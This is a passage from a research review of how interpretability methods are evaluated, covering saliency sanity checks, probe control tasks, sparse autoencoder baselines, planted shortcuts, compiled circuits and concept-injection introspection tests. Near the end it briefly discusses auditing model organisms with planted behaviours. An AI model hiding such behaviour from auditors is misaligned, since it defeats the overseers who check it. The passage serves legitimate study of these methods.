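Integrated Gradients and a simpler method, gradient times input, gave mixed results. In their maps of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map regardless of what the network has learned. Someone looking only at which regions are bright could easily mistake a random network's map for a trained network's. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and the signed rank correlation with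 the original map fell to zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 follow-up, found the same sudden drop for Integrated Gradients.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a faithful method can fail a randomisation test because of the images chosen. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may well do so too, so a faithful method could highlight it for both.

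Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each input was a pair of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. For the trained network, both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient highlighted the photograph that mattered. For an untrained network, they highlighted both photographs. Guided Backprop therefore does depend on the model, at least on some tasks. They conclude that the randomisation test, when done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

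Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between tests. When they covered parts of images with blurred patches, Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of its showing under randomisation. They offer two reasons. One concerns SSIM, a common index of how alike two images are, which contains the factor

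(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of maps A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the index, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks look rather like noise, and this helps them pass.

They also argue that randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers filter out a patch of grass, no higher layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising one layer may barely change the output, so the explanation shouldn't change much either.

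This is a good argument against ranking methods by how much their maps change, but it does not justify trusting Guided Backprop, whose maps also persisted when every layer was randomised. Removal tests do not settle the dispute either, since Guided Backprop did worse than a random ranking in the retraining experiments of Hooker and colleagues. A failure on ordinary photographs is best treated as a warning and followed up with tests on images where the trained and random networks should respond to different things.

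Passing a randomisation test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps before and after randomisation, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test can't support that conclusion, because a map of pure noise would pass too.

### Control tasks for probes

Linear probes and other small classifiers trained on activations have a similar weakness. A probe that predicts parts of speech with 97% accuracy may be using information the network has computed, or it may have learned the task from its own training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising.

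The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 options as the real parts of speech. A word keeps its tag wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be tagged 17. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for ELMo, an early language model. An MLP in the table is a probe with one extra non-linear layer.

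| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The two probes are about equally accurate. But the large MLP memorised arbitrary tags almost as well as it learned real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Making the MLP smaller reduced this problem with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, the usual way of constraining such probes, did not reliably help.

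Selectivity can also change what we conclude about the network. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but much more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may just mean that the probe can identify the word more easily from that layer.

That possibility is a problem for the method, which assumes that success on the control task is due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model. The probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. Activations record which word is present, which helps any probe memorise. Low selectivity is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the linguistic information is missing.

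Control tasks remain standard, and the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as the baseline for probes. A stricter version swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, so the probe has no fixed rule to memorise. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes of this kind averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy on a parity task where guessing gives 50%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. A gap this large means the activations must contain the information that the real probes decode.

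### How sparse autoencoders are trained and scored

Hewitt and Liang's probes look for something specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder has to find its own features, and nobody has a list of the right ones. It takes a vector x of activations and computes

h = ReLU(W_E·x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D·h + b_D

The first line is the encoder. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and each entry of h gives the strength of one feature. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, which are the columns of W_D. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimise

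‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

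Nothing in this objective requires a feature to mean anything. As Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out, an SAE with unlimited features could in theory rebuild every input perfectly with one feature at a time and offer no insight at all. Their benchmark scores SAEs on eight measures, and they applied it to more than 200 SAEs. Four kinds of measure matter most for the experiments below:

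- Reconstruction, often given as explained variance, 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖². A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.
- The automated interpretability score, which is how accurately a language model can predict from a short description of a feature which texts activate it.
- Sparse probing, the accuracy of a probe that sees only the few features most related to a concept, often just one.
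- Causal editing, which uses a test called RAVEL. The researchers transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The score averages success on the intended change and on leaving the rest alone.

These measures can disagree. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than others at reconstruction but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate features.

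### Features found in networks that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomisation test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. As a further control, they used the trained models but gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, so there was nothing consistent to find.

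In the largest model, interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the scrambled-word control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in smaller models.

A likely reason is that text already has the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to recover, since any passage uses only a few of the many possible words. If the input is a sparse mixture x = D·z, multiplying it by random weights W gives (W·D)·z, which is the same sparse mixture in new directions. An SAE can recover a feature for a particular word from that mixture, and a language model can describe the feature correctly, even though the feature came from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

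Heap and colleagues found that one measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones, namely how widely each feature's activation spreads over different words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a growing variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they still responded to only one word or a few. The researchers say explicitly that SAEs may well capture more in trained models than in random ones, but they object that an average interpretability score doesn't show it.

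### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE rather than the language model. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave the SAEs advantages such as the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They then compared each true direction with the nearest one in the SAE using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

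When all features were equally common, the TopK sparse autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200 features at a similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. All four had an explained variance of about 0.71, so that measure could not show that TopK had recovered far more features.

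Part of the shortfall in the second setting comes from rare features. The rarest appeared about three times in a million samples, so missing them barely increases an SAE's reconstruction error. Rarity can't explain the failures when all features were equally common.

The result depends on the artificial data. On a benchmark with correlated features, the same designs had average similarities between 0.31 and 0.83, with TopK again the best. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used that benchmark with its recommended settings and a slightly different measure, and most of the trained SAEs scored between 0.56 and 0.79. The near-total failure seems specific to certain designs and settings, but the warning about explained variance still applies.

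Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines for real activations, mainly from Google's Gemma-2-2B. The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The frozen encoder has fixed random weights that determine what each feature responds to, and learns only the threshold and the decoder. The table gives results for BatchTopK at one layer with 160 active features.

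| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim is that the baselines match trained SAEs. The baselines score 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder, and neither baseline does well on both tasks. Across designs, layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

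The baselines have also learned a good deal, which makes them an imperfect control. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, and the encoder determines which texts activate a feature. The interpretability score depends on those texts. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given true feature lying within its reach is practically zero. That is correct for exact alignment, but a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point. Unrelated directions in a space this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 lowers the reachable 0.6 to about 0.3, yet the editing score fell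 only from 0.73 to 0.68, so a weaker form of the researchers' point still holds.

At the other two layers tested, one of them in Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would get no credit for the intended change and full credit for leaving everything else alone. The baselines scored similarly, so editing hardly worked for any of the SAEs at these layers.

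The remaining results are still a serious problem for the benchmarks. Among 73,728 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and a probing score of 0.72 means much less when random directions score 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how SAEs are evaluated, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each measure.

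Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, reaches a similar view of the benchmark by a different method. He found two of its measures of how well features separate concepts unusable. On one of them, spurious correlation removal, a perfect SAE built from the true features of artificial data scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. With some settings, scores on both measures got worse as training went on. Sparse probing tracked the true quality of SAEs, with rank correlations of up to 0.87, and a version using 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable measure in the audit. This partly defends probing against the criticism from Korznikov and colleagues. However, probing accuracy was above 0.99 for nearly all the trained SAEs on the simplest artificial tasks, so it could not distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones.

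### Whether the same features appear again

If SAE features are real parts of a model, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them again. Chanin cites an experiment by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs that differed only in their random starting point shared about 30% of their features.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same feature in the reference, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. As the training data increased, the proportion of shared features rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, and from 28% to 41% to 47% for the standard ReLU design.

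Reconstruction came close to the reference long before the features came close to the reference features. Weaker matches between features were common but often meaningless. For example, a feature for the word "average" in statistical writing was matched with a feature for mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

Even these figures may make SAEs look better than they are. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matching features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues observed that early in training, decoder directions are still close to their starting points even though reconstruction is already near its final level. Features that share a starting point may therefore match partly because neither has moved far from it.

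The best defence of SAEs here is that individual features vary from run to run but together cover the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the unstable features carry little information and cluster in small subspaces that do reappear across runs. Two SAEs may then describe the same region of activation space with different sets of axes. That would support claims about the region, but a researcher who treats a single labelled feature as a component of the model needs to show that it appears in other runs.

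## Tests on models whose workings are known in advance

Random baselines can expose a method whose explanations don't depend on what a network learned, but they can't show that an explanation is right. That requires a correct explanation to compare it with, which nobody has for ordinary networks. Some researchers therefore create cases where they know the answer in advance. They generate artificial data, plant a shortcut in a training set, write a network's algorithm themselves, or add a concept to its activations, then check whether an explanation method finds what they put there. Korznikov and colleagues did this when they tested SAEs on artificial activations with known directions.

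An explanation should be checked against what the model uses, which may differ from what determines the labels. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) draws this distinction. For the network that recognised huskies by the snow, the correct answer is the snow. Researchers who plant a pattern in the data therefore also have to establish that the model relies on it.

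### Synthetic birds and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues started from FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of computer-drawn birds. Each bird consists of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail, and the combination of parts determines its class. The training images include birds with parts missing, so a bird without wings doesn't look unfamiliar to the network. This allows a simple definition of the true importance of part j:

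gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

where f is the model's score. The researchers turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and trained an image classifier on them. They also recorded the distance from the centre of each silhouette to successive points on its outline, which gave sequences of up to 1,251 numbers for a time-series classifier. For tables, they trained a network on three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. There they defined a feature's true importance as the change in the score when the feature drops by one step.

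They scored an attribution e by its overlap with the true importances g, Σⱼ min(eⱼ, gⱼ). Both were scaled to add up to 1, so a perfect explanation scores 1. Four of the nine methods are new to this report. RISE averages a model's scores over many randomly masked copies of the input, and DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference input. LORE fits simple rules near the input. T-SHAP calculates Shapley values for stretches of a time series, and they tested two versions of it.

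| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| T-SHAP (windows) | – | 0.42 | – |
| T-SHAP (regions of interest) | – | 0.39 | – |

The definition of true importance almost guarantees the gradient's score of 0.98. Lowering a feature by 0.01 changes the model's score by about 0.01 times the gradient, and the 0.01 disappears when the numbers are scaled to add up to 1. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compared each input with one whose features were all 0, which measures something different, so a low score on this test doesn't make them wrong.

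The silhouette scores can also mislead. Every pixel in a part has the same true importance, so a method that marks only the edge of an important wing loses points. On a second measure, which compares important pixels with randomly chosen ones, LIME scored 0.93 and KernelSHAP 0.85, while the gradient scored 0.50, no better than chance. But LIME and KernelSHAP first divided the picture into segments that separated the bird from the background, so they could score well by locating the bird without identifying the parts that mattered.

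Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every kind of data. They also defined importance differently for birds and for tables, which probably explains some of the variation, though their conclusion may still be true. Removing one part at a time also gives redundant parts a true importance of zero, as in the small model with the maximum.

### Shortcuts planted in training data

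Researchers can plant a shortcut by adding an artificial artefact to ordinary photographs and training an ordinary network on them, but it is hard to make sure that the network uses the artefact. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) checked an earlier dataset in which the background perfectly predicted whether a photograph showed a dog or a bird. A network could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so an explanation that highlighted the animal might have been correct after all.

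They fixed this by spoiling the original labels:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r, and otherwise switch it to the other class. Expected accuracy without the artefact then cannot exceed max(r, 1 − r).
2. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network. If its accuracy is well above that limit, it must be using the artefact.

With r = 0.5 the labels are coin flips, and a network that gets over 95% of them right owes nearly all its success to the artefact. The share of attribution that falls on the artefact's region R should then be close to 100%:

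Attr% = Σ_{i in R} |sᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |sᵢ|

where sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, using watermarks, blurring, noise and changes of brightness or hue as artefacts. Of the five attribution methods they tested, SHAP did best, with an average of 69%. The artefacts covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%. Most methods did no better as the artefact became more visible. SHAP improved with more visible watermarks, but developers most need help with artefacts they can't easily see. The methods also did worse on images where the network's evidence was the absence of a watermark. For these images, a faithful map would highlight the place where the watermark could have been.

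For text, the researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Yet articles received 8.6% of the attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of the words. This is the clearest evidence in the study against treating attention as an explanation.

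They also tested models that select a rationale and classify the review from those words alone. If F is the set of selected words and C the set that carries the label,

precision = |F ∩ C| / |F|  and  recall = |F ∩ C| / |C|

Precision is the share of the model's selected words that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant words that the model selected. Both were nearly perfect in the simple case. When only the articles in one half of a review carried the label, the models also selected irrelevant articles from the other half, and precision fell.

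### Whether people notice a shortcut nobody mentioned

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, a developer usually doesn't know which spurious signal to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as flawed if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the class with the planted signal. To count as sound, a network had to move fewer than 10% for every signal.

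The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew to include it in the test images, but they also produced false positives. On tagged dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps for the flawed network had a similarity of 0.71 to a map highlighting only the tag, compared with 0.76 for a network that ignored the tag. These figures use SSIM, the index that Binder and colleagues criticised, but a viewer could hardly tell from such maps which network relied on the tag. All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blur.

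The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants answered from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user specifies. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives median ratings. "Warned" means that the researchers had told participants about possible shortcuts.

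| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, not warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV leaned towards rejecting the flawed model. Without a warning, explanations lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. This helped somewhat, but the influential images lowered ratings of the sound model just as much. TCAV also works only if somebody suspects the shortcut, because the user has to name the concept to test. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and is more hopeful, concluding that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. The two results are compatible if explanations contain traces of a shortcut that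 people fail to notice.

### Programs compiled into network weights

When researchers plant a shortcut in a network, they know what the network uses but not how it computes the answer. To test claims about circuits, they need a network whose whole algorithm they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In a transformer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process each position separately. Both read from and add to a shared list of numbers at each position, called the residual stream.

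One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. List the values that each node can take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite.
3. Translate each node separately. An operation on single positions becomes an MLP layer, and one that combines positions becomes an attention head.
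4. Assign these pieces to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks. Any method for finding circuits should find these two components.

Transformers compiled from known programs are unusually tidy, with most weights equal to zero and no two variables sharing space. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover programs from these weights, and it reproduced the program exactly in over 30% of cases. No comparable tool exists for ordinary transformers. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed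 sorting network stayed almost perfectly accurate, but it encoded positions differently, and the original program no longer described it exactly.

### Networks trained to implement a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) offers a better compromise by training transformers from scratch to carry out the algorithms of compiled ones. It contains 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. For each of those 85, the researchers assign every component of the compiled network to a component in the same layer of the new one, and leave some of the new network's attention heads unassigned. They then train the new network with three goals combined.

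First, the new network has to give correct answers on ordinary inputs. Second, it has to respond like the program when the researchers patch a component. Suppose the input is "xacx" and they replace the marks for "x" with those from the input "aaaa". The program now outputs 0 everywhere, and so must the new network when they patch the assigned component in the same way. Third, patching an unassigned component must leave the answer unchanged. In symbols, where b is the input, s is the input that supplies the replacement, H is the program and N is the network, the penalties for the patching goals are

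Σ Loss(H(b; V ← s), N(b; V′ ← s))  and  Σ Loss(y_b, N(b; U ← s))

V′ is the component assigned to V, U is any unassigned component, and y_b is the correct answer for b. Without the second penalty, components outside the intended circuit influenced the output. The main networks used this penalty and passed every patching check on held-out data.

Because the correct circuit is a known list of connections, researchers can score a method by how well it separates these from the rest. Most methods give every connection a number. Suppose a network has 10 connections, 3 of them in the circuit, and a method ranks those three 1st, 2nd and 5th. Keeping the top four gives a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/3. Keeping the top five raises precision to 3/5 and recall to 1.

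Researchers use AUROC to avoid choosing a cut-off. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the share of wrong connections included, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct connection ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example, there are 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs and the method orders 19 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.90. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

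Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tries removing connections and keeps those whose removal matters, clearly beat subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons, based mainly on circuits worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two. ACDC also beat edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, but it did not beat a more careful version that uses integrated gradients.

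The methods ranked differently in another test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a network with a known circuit for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The best method, a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients, scored 0.81, and plain attribution patching scored between 0.73 and 0.78. Exact patching, which patches each connection and measures the exact effect, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random rankings. Yet in GPT-2, an ordinary language model, exact patching found the circuits that best reproduced the model's behaviour on this task. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples, and that the effects of individual connections may not sum to their combined effect. The scores are also weak evidence because they come from a single network.

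Even in a model whose circuit is known, which components affect the output depends on how the tester intervenes. Gupta and colleagues found that only components in the circuit affected the output when they replaced activations with their averages, but some components outside it also did when they set activations to zero. This is probably because training allowed those components to contribute a constant amount, which zeroing removes.

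### Concepts planted in activations

Self-explanations are harder to check than circuits, because nobody knows what a language model's report about its own processing should say. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, created cases where part of the answer is known. The experiment works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust". Subtract the average activations for other words, which leaves a vector for "dust".
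2. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the vector to the activations at one layer while the model answers. In control trials, add nothing.
4. Count a success if the answer is coherent, reports an injected thought and names the concept. The report must also come before the word itself appears, so that the model can't infer the concept from its own text.

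With the best layer and strength, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. To check whether the vectors simply make a model more likely to answer "yes", Lindsey also tested unrelated questions and found no such effect. The failures matter as much to anyone relying on self-explanations. In one trial with "ocean" injected, the model denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

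Later work separates noticing an injection from identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials at its best layer, but named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. This suggests that the model detects a disturbance but often makes up the concept it names.

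Their controls also narrow the finding. At many layers, the injected model said "yes" just as often when asked whether a different model had received an injection. The effect remained at some layers, but even there Qwen3-235B sometimes reported feeling that it had hands. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar problem with factual questions that models often get wrong. Injection also shifted these answers towards "yes", in some conditions more than it shifted answers about introspection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that the test is completely confounded in small models, because injection makes them more likely to say "yes" in general.

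*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the best evidence that larger models' reports reflect more than this bias. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma3-27B reported an injection in 42.3% of control trials and about as often in real ones, so its reports did not reliably distinguish the two. OLMo-3.1-32B began to detect injections only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The paper also finds that Gemma uses largely separate mechanisms for detecting an injection and naming what was injected. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. A low score may therefore partly reflect a learned habit of denying inner states.

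These experiments show that a model's report can depend on its activations. They don't validate ordinary self-explanations, since noticing a foreign concept is a different task from describing the reasons for an answer.

### Are planted mechanisms too simple?

The main objection to all these tests is that training may produce messier mechanisms than the ones researchers plant. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers. Each InterpBench network performs one small task, whereas a language model performs a vast number with the same weights. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds that there are too few distinct cases to test whether a method trained on some circuits can find others. It also notes that no established procedure yields provably correct circuits for real transformers, so nobody can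 directly measure how well results transfer.

Defenders reply that even an easy test is useful. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes synthetic settings as a laboratory for checking methods before deployment, and Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks a minimum bar. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on their small networks won't give faithful results on the largest ones.

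That last argument assumes that planted circuits are easier to find in every respect, but the paper's own results cast doubt on this. Gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because training continued until every patching check succeeded, and this may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Exact patching also failed on a planted circuit, though it did well on GPT-2. A method's failure on a planted circuit is strong evidence against it only when the tester can rule out side effects of how the circuit was planted.

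The way researchers plant something in a model also affects how easily others find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the ease of finding planted behaviours depends strongly on the training procedure. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measures of how realistic such models are, and finds that these measures correlate with how well auditors do. It notes that the measures are only proxies for realism and that the correlation doesn't establish causation.

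Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same size. The weights had similar distributions, and ACDC's results on the ordinary networks were closer to its results on theirs than to its results on compiled ones. This answers the complaint about tidy weights, but not the one about scale.

The objection is weakest for planted shortcuts, because developers can run the test with their own data and network. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers train one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check that the chosen method highlights it. If the method misses a watermark planted in a developer's X-rays, for example, it is a poor choice for finding subtler shortcuts in the same images.

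## Tests that intervene on a model's internal components

To test a claim that certain components of an ordinary language model do a task, researchers change what those components compute and check whether the model's answer changes as it should if the claim is true. This applies the removal test to activations instead of words or pixels.

The most studied example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which GPT-2 Small usually completes with "Mary". In 2023 Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) summarises the proposed algorithm as finding the two names, detecting which one is repeated, and predicting the other. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal where the repeated name appears. Name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to skip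 the repeated name and copy the other one into the answer.

Researchers usually measure the answer by a difference in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words:

m = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

For GPT-2 Small, m averages about 3.5 on sentences like this one, so the model gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation is the simplest test. The researcher runs the model on the sentence and records m, then runs it again with one component's output set to zero or to its average over many sentences. If ablating a name mover head lowers m a lot and ablating randomly chosen heads doesn't, the name mover head matters for the answer.

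Activation patching uses a more natural replacement, taken from a counterfactual input:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record m.
2. Run it on "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to" and store the activations. Neither Mary nor John is repeated here, so the model has little reason to prefer one to the other.
3. Run the original sentence again, but give one component its stored value from the sentence about Bob. Everything after it in the network recomputes as usual.
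4. Record how far m has fallen.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction. They run the sentence about Bob, restore one component to its value from the original sentence, and see how much of the preference for Mary comes back. With x for the original sentence, x′ for the counterfactual and C for the component,

necessity = m(x) − m(x with C from x′)

sufficiency = m(x′ with C from x) − m(x′)

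The two can disagree when components are redundant, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness did for rationales.

Mueller and colleagues use counterfactual inputs throughout their benchmark, and cite the argument that patching from such inputs gives a component only values it would really take. The choice of counterfactual also limits what the test can find. A head that only registers that a name should come next will have much the same activation for both sentences, so patching it has little effect, and the test finds only heads that respond to the repetition.

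### The replacement value can decide the verdict

In a typical demonstration, published in 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, the language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", but it still answered "Scar" when they instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) uses smaller models to examine how much such a result establishes about the neurons.

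In the first of two studies, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and selected 12 neurons based on their effect when zeroed. Zeroing all 12 cut the answer margin (the right option's logit minus the wrong one's) by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. On ten new questions, zeroing the 12 selected neurons cut the margin by 24%. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

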